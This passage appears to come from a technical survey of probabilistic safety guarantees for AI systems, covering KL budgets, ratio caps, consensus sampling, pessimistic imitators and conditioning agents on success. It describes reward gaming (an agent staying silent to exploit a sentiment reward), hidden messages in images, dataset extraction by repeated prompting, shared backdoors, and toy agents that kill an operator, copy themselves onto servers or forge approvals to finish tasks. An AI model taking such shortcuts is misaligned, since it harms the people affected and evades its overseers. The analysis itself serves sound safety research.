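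This protection comes from the length of the passage, so it disappears when a single token decides the outcome. A KL budget then permits the same worst case as for any rare catastrophe, and carrying over unused budget makes it worse. If none of a budget of 0.1 nats per token is used for 69 tokens, it accumulates to about 6.9 nats, which is enough for a one-in-a-billion harmful token to appear more than a third of the time. The max-divergence version would still limit that token's probability to one in a million. He et al. suggest using their method for safety restrictions and for preventing leaks of sensitive information. The max-divergence version is the right choice for these uses when a single token can do the damage.

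Budgets also have to hold at the tokens that matter, not just on average. Vyas and colleagues applied their smaller-probability rule token by token to models with 350 million parameters. The average bound on the max-divergence was only 7% of the next token's entropy (its average surprise). If that held for every token, the probability of copying a passage would fall exponentially with its length. But the average is least informative for memorized passages. He and colleagues found that very large divergences between their risky and safe models were more common after excerpts from copyrighted books than after story prompts or biographies.

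### Models that meet the standard and still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves, with two constructions, that near access-free models can reproduce their training data word for word, even when the standard uses max-divergence.

The first uses a training method that builds a lookup table alongside an ordinary model. The table indexes each work in the training data by a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns that work. Otherwise, it generates output as usual.

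Suppose we split the data in two, train a model on each half by this method, and combine them with the smaller-probability rule. Suppose also that a poem is in the first half only, and the prompt describes its ideas. The first model outputs the poem with probability 1. The second, which was not trained on the poem, gives it a probability of, say, 2^−500. The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for every other text, so rescaling raises the poem's probability from 2^−500 to 1.

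This is consistent with the theorems, because the sum Z is 2^−500, which makes the cap on the ratio 2^500 and the bound on copying 1. The rule in effect conditions on the two models agreeing, and on this prompt they agree only on the poem. That agreement is as rare as the catastrophe, so the 1/p cap is vacuous. The algorithm's guarantee lets k vary with the prompt, so k can be enormous on the prompts that lead to copying.

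Cohen's second construction keeps k fixed and small. The safe model ignores the prompt and answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. The deployed model treats the training data as a string of bits and the prompt as a position in that string. With k = 1, it answers with the bit at that position. This at most doubles the probability of any answer, so the cap holds on every prompt. But a user who asks for each position in turn recovers the whole dataset.

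A smaller k only slows this down. At k = 0.1 bits, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time, so the user has to repeat each question and take the majority answer. For a passage of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, about 5,300 repetitions per bit are enough to recover the whole passage with 99% confidence. That's 42 million prompts in total, which a program could send automatically.

A ratio cap on single answers therefore doesn't cap what a user can assemble from many of them. Over N prompts, the cap on the whole conversation grows to 2^(kN), as it does for a quantilizer that makes repeated choices. The safe model would produce the 8,000 bits by chance with probability 2^−8,000, so at k = 0.1 bits per prompt, the upper bound on the probability of producing them reaches 1 after 80,000 prompts and no longer guarantees anything.

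Both constructions are artificial, since nobody trying to prevent copying would build a lookup table of copyrighted works. Cohen also discusses a practical attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model protected by a variant of CP-k. Prompting the model with an image's original caption produced an infringing copy 0.40% of the time, and keeping the best of repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. With prompts optimized for the attack, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. The variant accepted a fixed fraction of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the CP-k theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Cohen still regards the attack as strong evidence of weakness in CP-k.

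His own proposal puts the ratio cap on training. A training method is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing one item of data changes the probability of any set of resulting models by at most a factor of e^ε. The same factor then limits everything a user does with the model, however many prompts that takes. If each protected work appears in at most one training item, Cohen proves that the user's risk of copying is at most

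(e^ε × N + 1) × β,

where N is the number of protected works in the data and β is the most likely the user would be to copy a work if the model had never seen it. (A common, weaker form of differential privacy adds a failure term here too.)

The bound is often too large to be useful. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical for large datasets, partly because it adds up the risk over every work, including those unrelated to what the user is writing.

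### From copying to unsafe outputs in general

The mathematics of near access-freeness doesn't depend on C being a set of copies. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the approach to any set of unsafe outputs, including those nobody can recognize by inspection, such as an image that hides a secret message. The method takes several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but it doesn't require knowing which.

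In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output from it and looks up the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it hasn't accepted an output after R rounds, it abstains.

The chance of returning a given output in one round is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This is never more than the average probability under the s safest models. With at most R rounds, the risk is at most R times the average risk of those s models, for any set of unsafe outputs. Suppose two of three models produce an unsafe output one time in a million and the third always does. Picking a model at random gives an unsafe output a third of the time, while consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 20 does so at most 20 times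 in a million.

The limit on rounds also fixes the problem in Cohen's first construction. With two models and s = 1, consensus sampling draws from the same distribution as the smaller-probability rule, except that it can abstain. On the prompt that describes the poem, it outputs the poem with probability at most R × 2^−500 and almost always abstains. The smaller-probability rule must always answer, so its cap of 1/Z grows as the models agree less.

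The algorithm may abstain too often to be useful. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, it abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, or 12% for R = 20. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. But Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. They expect the method to work better for short, constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

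Their image experiment avoids this difficulty. Two of the three sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. This confirms that the algorithm works when safe models agree perfectly, but it doesn't measure how often independently trained models would agree. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate also extends to 12%.

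The guarantee again covers one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits from the unsafe models, or 4.4 bits at R = 20. The card number in their experiment takes 67 bits, so the bound rules out leaking all of it in 15 responses but not in 16.

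## A learned imitator in place of the human

Consensus sampling needs at least one safe model, and a quantilizer needs a base distribution that its designers trust. The usual choice is a careful human, because if that person's actions are tolerable, a limited departure from them should be tolerable too. But nobody can draw a billion samples from a person, so developers draw them from a model trained to imitate people. Both bounds then compare the conditioned model with the unconditioned model, and they don't limit how far either model is from the person.

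### A fault of one part in a million

Suppose a model M imitates people perfectly except that, one time in a million, it behaves in some alien way that no person would. With H for the human distribution and A for the alien one,

M = 0.999999 × H + 0.000001 × A.

If human outputs succeed at a hard task one time in a billion and alien outputs succeed 1% of the time, a random output from M is a human success with probability 1 in a billion and an alien success with probability 10 in a billion. After conditioning on success, 10 of every 11 outputs, or about 91%, are alien.

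Both bounds hold. Since p is 11 in a billion, the divergence from M is 18.3 nats and the ratio cap is 91 million. Alien behavior has become only 909,000 times as likely. But its probability started at one in a million, and 91 million times that is more than 1, so the cap rules nothing out. If the developers could have conditioned the human distribution instead, none of the outputs would be alien.

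How much the fault matters depends on how hard the task is for people. The table keeps the alien success rate at 1%.

| Human success rate | Alien share of successes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 91% |

The fault also raises M's success rate to 11 times a person's, so a developer who picks models by success rate would prefer M to a perfect imitator.

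Without selection, M is alien one time in a million, which may be acceptable. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk. Even if they are right, developers might still introduce risk by selecting from the imitator's outputs or training it further.

### Why training barely penalizes the fault

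Language models learn to imitate by minimizing the average of log(1/M(x)) over human text. That average equals D(H||M) plus a constant, so training lowers D(H||M). Every human output is at most 1/0.999999 times as likely under H as under M, so D(H||M) is at most about a millionth of a nat. Removing the fault entirely would lower the training loss by at most that much per document.

A large dataset can still provide strong evidence. Over a billion documents, a perfect imitator would score 1,000 nats better than M in total. But with a fault of one part in a billion, the gap over the same data would be only 1 nat, and the fault would still account for 91% of successes on a task that people manage one time in a trillion. If the fault appears only in situations that the training data doesn't contain, the data provides no evidence against it.

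Known guarantees for imitation shrink at a similar rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, between a learned policy and the expert. With n demonstrations and a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert, the distance is at most

2 × log(number of candidates/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fault like M's, the squared distance is about the weight of the alien part. With a billion candidates and δ at 1%, the bound doesn't bring that weight below one in a billion until n reaches about 51 billion.

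The opposite mistake raises D(H||M) far more. If a model gives zero probability to something that people do one time in a million, D(H||M) is infinite. Training therefore pushes a model to cover everything in the data, which best-of-n sampling also needs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by how often an output from the data is at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. It proves that next-token training can do well on this measure even when the KL divergence for whole sequences is large. M's coverage is almost perfect, since it makes no human output noticeably less likely. But a safety argument needs a limit on M(x)/H(x), and coverage limits H(x)/M(x) instead.

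Some error is probably unavoidable in a model trained this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives errors from the training objective: minimizing it leads to calibrated probabilities, and a calibrated base model has to make some mistakes. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" avoids these mistakes, but it isn't calibrated.

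### Small divergences do not add up to a small divergence

Fine-tuning under a KL penalty limits D(agent||model). As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, this penalizes a policy only for outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. An agent that copies a fault already present in the reference incurs no penalty. The reference may also be further from human behavior than the original imitator. In *ARMOR*'s experiments, the reference is the best reinforcement learning checkpoint so far, because keeping the policy near the base model quickly made performance worse.

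*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that even when the agent is close to the model and the model is close to the person, there may be no limit on how far the agent is from the person. (Michael Cohen, the lead author, is not the Cohen of the copyright results.) Suppose a person never performs some action, a model performs it with a small probability ε, and an agent is identical to the model. Then D(person||model) is about ε and D(agent||model) is zero, but D(agent||person) is infinite.

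Ratio caps do combine by multiplication. If the agent is at most a times as likely as the model to produce any given output, and the model is at most b times as likely as the person, then the agent is at most a × b times as likely as the person. But training provides no useful value of b, and in the mixture b is infinite.

### Why a Bayesian imitator leaves room for alien behavior

The mixture contains a fault by assumption, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that an idealized imitator must contain one. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the model's program. Trusted humans choose the first k actions, the imitator updates on them, and an agent then maximizes a utility function U while staying close to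 the imitator in KL divergence.

Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the agent's first chance to email the White House. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any model of the demonstrator. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and from then on searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds a target v, set just below the best possible.
2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits. These cover the code for U, E and the search, plus a number derived from v that tells the search when to stop. The second program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
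3. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can favor one over the other.
4. When E happens, programs of the second kind therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, and the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.

So the near-optimal policy diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give this alien behavior a weight of about one in a million, as in the mixture.

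Step 4 holds for every sequence, so it limits the largest ratio as well as the average log ratio. Replacing the KL budget with a ratio cap of 2^Δ would therefore permit the same policy. The failure comes from the base distribution, since the policy satisfies both bounds. This differs from the worst case for a KL budget, where a policy exploits the gap between the average and the maximum.

More demonstrations help very little, because Δ depends on the data mainly through the complexity of E. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the history grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching time step 10^12 is unprecedented and takes few bits to describe. Until such an event, the agent can imitate the model exactly, which uses none of its divergence budget.

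The theorem matters only if near-maximal utility is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues argue is often the case when U is imperfect. It may also be less alarming than it looks, because it may not cover small budgets. They describe the code for the search as small, but if Δ were 1,000 bits, the guarantee would apply only to budgets of at least 693 nats. An agent allowed 0.1 nats per token would reach that in about 7,000 tokens. No real system runs Solomonoff induction, so they connect the theorem to neural networks through Ilya Sutskever's conjecture that networks generalize well because they share its preference for short programs.

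Readers of the forum post by Cohen and colleagues disagreed about how widely the argument applies. One replied that if an agent can extrapolate reward to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behavior too, so imitation isn't clearly the weaker guide. Another answered that reward can be extrapolated further, because a person can recognize a win at chess or a cure for malaria without recognizing the intermediate steps as things they might do. The second reply seems right for the tasks considered here, where human behavior rarely leads to success, though the first may well hold for routine tasks.

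### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate sentiment model's score for how positive the reply is. The agent starts from Mixtral's own predictions and has a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

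When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each time. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and staying silent added little. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence reliably, but it used almost all of them trying and had moderate success.

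When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the budget fixed, empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20. Halving the average divergence per token therefore did not make the behavior more normal.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose the agent named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

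| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The way the experiment tracked the budget leaves little room for the explanation that the agent behaved normally in most conversations and very abnormally in a few. The method subtracts each token's actual log ratio from the remaining budget, so a conversation can go far over budget only by overshooting on a single token. The budget therefore worked much like a cap on the ratio.

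This is decent evidence that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with little divergence, but weak evidence for the more worrying part of the theory, that policies with near-maximal reward are simple and therefore also require little divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence would be simple even if it weren't optimal, and this reward model happened to favor it.

They also infer that the agent's divergence from the training data is probably above 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral is at most 10. Their reason is that e^10 is about 22,026, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing.

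The inference is exact for a behavior that the agent always shows. Making an event of probability p certain requires a divergence of at least log(1/p) nats, so if the behavior's rate in the data is below 1 in 22,026, the divergence from the data is above 10 nats. By the same reasoning, Mixtral must show the behavior in at least 1 in 22,026 conversations on average. Anyone could check this by sampling from it.

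If the agent shows the behavior only some of the time, the behavior must be rarer in the data to guarantee a divergence above 10 nats. If the agent shows it in 90% of conversations, the rate in the data must be below about 1 in 96,000. At 50%, it must be below 1 in 1.9 billion. The 10-nat agent was silent only part of the time, so its threshold is lower than 1 in 22,000. The conclusion may still be true, but it requires assuming that silent teachers are rarer than that.

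### Does a KL limit keep bad outcomes very unlikely?

In their introduction, Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit ensures that very bad outcomes remain very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This is wrong as a general statement, even with a perfect imitator. By the worst-case formula for a KL budget, an outcome with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base policy can reach a probability of 51.6% with a budget of 10 nats and 97.1% with 20 nats.

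The remark does hold for outcomes that the base policy never produces, because giving them any probability makes the KL divergence infinite. In this respect KL divergence is better than total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A limit of 0.1 on that distance would let an agent move 10% of its probability to an outcome that the base policy never produces. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the agent's expected utility become more likely, however trustworthy the base policy is.

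But a learned imitator rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so the protection for impossible outcomes is useful only if the imitator gives zero probability to whatever the person would never do.

### An imitator that stays below the person

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator with this property. It keeps a posterior distribution over models of the demonstrator and uses only a top set of the most probable ones. A model belongs to this set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

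Suppose the top set contains two models, and the second happens to be the true demonstrator.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Model 2 (true) | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Imitator acting alone | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Total, with the demonstrator's answers | 60% | 36% | 4% | |

As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action on its own. That is, M(x) ≤ H(x) for every x, where M is now this pessimistic imitator and requests for help don't count as outputs. The inequality holds at each step, so multiplying the probabilities shows that it also holds for whole sequences of actions. A factor above 1 would compound over repeated choices, as a quantilizer's cap does.

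The inequality also survives conditioning. For any catastrophe C and any event E,

M(C|E) = M(C and E)/M(E) ≤ H(C and E)/M(E) ≤ H(C)/M(E).

This is the 1/p cap with the person's probability of catastrophe in place of the model's, and developers can estimate M(E) by sampling. More generally, if a change to M produces an agent that makes no output more than a times as likely as M does, the agent makes no output more than a times as likely as the person does. The log ratio of the agent to M is also never smaller than its log ratio to H, so D(agent||H) ≤ D(agent||M). Cohen and colleagues prove this inequality and propose the pessimistic imitator as the reference for KL penalties. They summarize the proposal as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

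In the mixture example, suppose the top set contains both the faulty model and the correct one. The minimum removes the alien part, and the imitator asks for help once in a million times. After conditioning on success, no outputs are alien. But success is now as rare as it is for people, so rejection sampling takes a billion draws on average, and the cap helps only against catastrophes that people cause with probability far below one in a billion. A KL budget would still have its own worst case, now measured from the person.

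### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to stay in the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it always does, with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. This assumes that the true model is among the candidates, which they concede is often unrealistic, and that the designers can estimate w well enough to set α.

A small α means more requests for help. The requests fade over time, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum, at most

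(number of actions) × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

With 10 actions, w at 1 in 1,000 and α at 1 in 100,000, the true demonstrator stays in the top set with 99% probability, and the bound is about 2.4 × 10^20. This is so large that an imitator could ask the demonstrator at every step, for longer than any system will run, without exceeding it.

The imitator may do much better in practice than the theorem's bound. In a simulated travel agency, it chose restaurants for three clients, who quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million candidate models, and α was 10^(−14). Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the occasions on which a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10^50. However, the true demonstrator was one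 of the candidates by design, and the models were simple enough to enumerate.

The last row of the table also counts the demonstrator's answers. Action 1 then happens 60% of the time instead of 50%, because the imitator sometimes asks for help and the demonstrator may choose action 1 anyway. The ratio of these two probabilities can reach 1 plus the probability of asking, and it compounds over time. For the combined system, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can prove only that an event's probability goes very slowly to zero as its probability under the demonstrator goes to zero. With the numbers above, the bound for even a single step is vacuous unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6,000,000). A developer can keep the simple inequality by discarding every run in which the imitator asked for help.

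The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the top set for a model class rich enough to describe people. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

### More practical relatives

Several other methods keep part of the idea. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the probability that an action causes harm by taking the highest estimate among the most probable theories about the world. If the true theory is in that set, the estimate is at least the true probability. This avoids modeling the person, but it still requires a Bayesian posterior and the true theory among the candidates.

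Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, avoid the posterior. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and its rate of requests both go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. But the theorem doesn't cap the probability of any single action, so it offers no protection if someone later selects among the agent's outputs. The bound on the average shortfall can also fall slowly. It shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation, so with 10 dimensions, a million steps only roughly halve it.

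In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) do use a ratio cap. They start from a policy known to be safe, collect data on how often its actions violate a constraint, and use the data to choose how far a better policy may raise the probability of any action. Rejection sampling then enforces the cap. The method guarantees that the expected rate of violations stays within a tolerance the user sets, and it worked in tests on medical question answering and biological sequence design. In the sequence design tests, a moderate limit even improved results, because the policy wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

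This partly solves the problem of the learned imitator, because developers measure the risk on the imitator itself and don't need to assume that it matches a person. But the measurements can't reveal very rare faults. If 30,000 samples contain no violation, the true rate could still be about 1 in 10,000, and a cap of 100 would let that rise to 1%. With the cap of 91 million in the mixture example, no feasible number of samples would be enough.

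Consensus sampling is the practical method most similar to the pessimistic imitator. With s = 1, it also uses the minimum over several models, and it abstains where the imitator would ask for help. Kalai and colleagues note that a single hostile model can force it to abstain at this setting. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to make the method more reliable by recording acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excluding models it identifies as unsafe for the task. Excluding a model can only raise the minimum, so the guarantee depends on never excluding the last safe model.

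Taking the minimum of two imitators removes their alien parts if those parts differ, but keeps any part they share. Models that learned from the same data with the same preference for simple patterns may share one. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in enough of the models, but that some jailbreaks already work on many models at once. The theorem about Solomonoff induction suggests that careful imitators are most likely to share alien behavior that is simple.

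## Conditioning an agent on finishing a long task

Suppose the base distribution is exactly how a trusted person would act. The 1/p cap can still fail to protect against catastrophe when an agent is conditioned on finishing a long task. A long task has many steps that can go wrong, so finishing it may be rarer under the base distribution than a catastrophe, which would make the cap vacuous. The cap also assumes that conditioning changes the world's behavior along with the agent's, but an agent controls only its own actions.

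### When success is rarer than the catastrophe

A toy model from an online discussion of quantilizers shows how quickly success can become the rarer of the two. An agent has to build a tower by placing a brick at each of N steps, with a human operator present. Under the base distribution, the agent places a normal brick with probability 1/4 at each step and a wobbly brick with probability 1/4. With probability r = 10^-20, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. The rest of the time it does nothing, which fails the task. The designers condition the agent on finishing the tower.

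In the first variant, both kinds of brick are acceptable. Without the button, a step goes right with probability 1/2, and the button adds only r. Given that the tower is finished, the probability that nobody died is therefore 1/(1 + 2r)^N, and the risk of a death is about 2rN.

In the second variant, the operator knocks the tower over if the agent places a wobbly brick while he is alive. Finishing without the button now takes N normal bricks in a row, which has probability (1/4)^N. If the agent first presses the button at step k, it needs k − 1 normal bricks before that step and N − k bricks of either kind after it. The probability of such a run is about

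(1/4)^(k−1) × r × (1/2)^(N−k).

Dividing this by (1/4)^N gives 4r × 2^(N−k). Adding up over all N possible values of k gives the odds of a killing in a finished tower:

4r × (2^N − 1) ≈ 4 × 10^-20 × 2^N.

The odds double with every brick because a dead operator makes each remaining step twice as likely to go right.

In both variants, the base probability of a killing is q ≈ Nr. The table compares the cap, q/p, with the actual risk.

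| Bricks | Cap, first variant | Risk, first variant | Cap, second variant | Risk, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10^-16 | 2 × 10^-19 | 1 × 10^-13 | 4 × 10^-17 |
| 30 | 3 × 10^-10 | 6 × 10^-19 | 35% | 4 × 10^-11 |
| 31 | 7 × 10^-10 | 6 × 10^-19 | Vacuous | 9 × 10^-11 |
| 50 | 0.06% | 1 × 10^-18 | Vacuous | 0.005% |
| 65 | Vacuous | 1.3 × 10^-18 | Vacuous | 60% |
| 75 | Vacuous | 1.5 × 10^-18 | Vacuous | 99.9% |

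In the second variant, the cap stops limiting the risk at 31 bricks, when finishing the tower becomes less likely than a killing. The actual risk at that point is still about one in ten billion. The risk passes one half at 65 bricks, where conditioning produces a divergence of about 89 nats. In the first variant, the cap has also stopped limiting the risk by 65 bricks, but the risk is only twice what it was without conditioning.

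So we can't tell from a vacuous cap whether an agent is dangerous. The outcome depends on the Bayes factor P(E|C)/P(E), and the cap is only an upper bound on that factor. At 65 bricks the factor is 2 in the first variant, where the cap is about 4 × 10^19, and about 9 × 10^17 in the second, where the cap is about 5 × 10^38.

In the second variant, each halving of r allows one more brick at the same risk, so safety training that makes the agent press the button a thousand times less often allows only ten more. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, r would have to be about 2 × 10^-302 to keep the risk at one half.

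The growth is still exponential if some details change. If the agent can press the button only on the first step, the risk passes one half at 66 bricks instead of 65. If each wobbly brick has only a 10% chance of making the operator knock the tower over, the odds grow by about 5% per brick instead of doubling, and the risk passes one half at 826 bricks.

### Which shortcuts behave like the second variant?

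The button is much more dangerous in the second variant because its benefit lasts for the rest of the task. An agent that copies itself onto a thousand servers gains a similar lasting benefit, because it can do more at every later step while the copies run. A shortcut that helps with a single step, such as copying one answer from a source the agent isn't allowed to use, is more like the first variant.

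Some theoretical work suggests that lasting advantages are useful for most goals. It considers agents that choose uniformly among all outcomes above some utility threshold, which is the same as conditioning a uniform base distribution on exceeding that threshold. If the outcomes available with power contain n copies of those available without it, where each copy is made by relabeling outcomes, then at least n times as many relabelings of a goal make the agent favor power as make it favor the alternative. But this counts every relabeling equally, and the goals people write down are hardly a random sample of them. So the theorem gives a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't estimate P(E|C)/P(E) for any real task.

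The tower model also underestimates how competent a base agent is likely to be. Few people building a tower misplace half their bricks and stop at every other step. Suppose instead that the base agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that a harmful action, still with probability 10^-20 per step, guarantees that every later step goes right. The cap then becomes vacuous only at about 3,770 steps, and the risk passes one half at about 4,120. A base agent that is better at the task needs less selection, so the cap remains useful for longer tasks.

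Testing a base distribution only on unselected samples is therefore a mistake. If its typical runs accomplish nothing, someone will resample until a run does something useful, so the relevant risk is the risk among useful runs.

### The agent's actions are conditioned, but the world isn't

The tower model has no randomness outside the agent. When there is such randomness, an agent can exceed the cap by a large factor even if success is common.

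Suppose an agent has to get an invoice approved. On 90% of days the manager approves it without being asked. On the other days the only way to succeed is to forge the approval, which the base agent does once in 1,000 such days. It therefore succeeds with probability

p = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001,

and forges in 0.01% of all runs. The cap is 1/0.9001 = 1.11, so conditioning on success should allow forgery in at most 0.0111% of runs.

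Among the base agent's successful runs, the rate of forgery is 0.0111%. But this rate is low partly because conditioning also changes the manager's behavior. The manager fails to approve the invoice in only 0.0111% of the conditioned runs, instead of 10%. An agent that imitates successful runs can't change how often the manager approves. It can only act as the base agent did when it succeeded from the same situation. Every successful run without the manager's approval contains a forgery, so the agent forges whenever the manager doesn't approve, which is 10% of the time. This is a thousand times the base agent's forgery rate, while the cap would allow an increase of at most 1.11 times.

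The divergence is also larger than log(1/p). The agent's actual runs diverge from the base agent's by 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69 nats, compared with ln(1/0.9001) = 0.105 nats for true conditioning. Because success is certain under both distributions, the difference of 0.59 nats is the divergence of the actual runs from the conditioned ones.

On longer tasks, the gap can make the guarantee worthless. If the agent needs twenty such invoices approved, the base agent succeeds 12.2% of the time and forges at least once in 0.2% of runs. The cap would limit forgery to 1.6% of runs, but the agent that applies the conditioned policy forges at least once in 88% of runs.

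*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the same problem for agents that plan by conditioning on high reward. Exact conditioning changes the probabilities of the starting state and the world's responses as well as those of the actions. An agent that plans this way assumes it has some control over its luck, so it may gamble because it expects to win. To fix this, Levine holds the world's probabilities fixed and optimizes only the actions, which turns the problem into reinforcement learning with a bonus for keeping the actions random. If a base policy replaces the uniformly random actions, this bonus becomes a KL penalty. This penalty would include the full 0.69 nats in the invoice example, but it still wouldn't cap the probability ratio.

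### A formula for how far the cap fails

V(s) is the base agent's probability of eventual success from situation s, and V(s,a) is that probability once it has taken action a. By Bayes' theorem, the conditioned policy multiplies the base agent's probability of action a by V(s,a)/V(s). The world's probabilities don't change, so the ratio of a whole run's probability under the conditioned policy to its probability under the base agent is the product of these factors over all its steps.

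If the world is deterministic, taking action a in situation s leads to one next situation, and V(s,a) equals V there. Each numerator then cancels the next denominator. In a successful run V ends at 1, so the product is 1/V(start). With a fixed starting point this is 1/p, exactly as for conditioning.

Chance breaks the cancellation, because V can change between an action and the next situation. A successful run then has the ratio

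(1/p) × the product of V before each chance event / V after it.

Good luck makes these factors smaller than 1, and bad luck makes them larger than 1. In the invoice example, the manager's failure to approve lowers the probability of success from 0.9001 to 0.001, a factor of 900. Multiplying this by the cap of 1.11 gives the thousandfold rise. After bad luck, the policy becomes more likely to take whatever actions can still succeed.

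A random starting point also counts as a chance event. When a language model writes, each chosen token is added to the text deterministically, but the prompt varies. Suppose a model solves 90% of its prompts every time and each of the others once in 1,000 attempts. Its overall success rate is again 0.9001. Yet training it to imitate its own successful answers can make an output to a hard prompt 1,000 times as likely. For a fixed prompt, the correct p is the success rate on that prompt.

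### How to keep the cap in a world with chance

The simple cap does hold if the model generates the whole sequence, including the world's responses. For example, if a model writes both sides of a conversation, we can discard every conversation that ends badly. This conditions the other speaker along with the agent, so the remaining conversations follow exactly P(.|E). But the guarantee covers only these generated conversations, not what happens when the same policy talks to a real person.

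Designers can also keep the cap for a real agent by drawing all its random choices in advance. Each draw is then a complete plan that fixes what the agent will do in every situation. They test plans in an accurate simulation until one succeeds, then run that plan in the real world. Conditioning makes no plan more than 1/p times as likely as before, and chance events in the real world are independent of which plan they chose, so no run, and hence no catastrophe, can become more than 1/p times as likely.

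In the invoice example, one plan in 1,000 includes forging the approval if the manager doesn't give it. These plans always succeed, while the rest succeed 90% of the time, so selection raises their share from 0.1% to 0.111%. The agent then forges in 0.0111% of runs, which is within the cap. Its success rate rises only from 90.01% to 90.011%, because forging was the only way to improve it.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead treats the unknown harm as a penalty on the reward in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under chance. It generalizes the case of repeated quantilization where harms are independent, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time.

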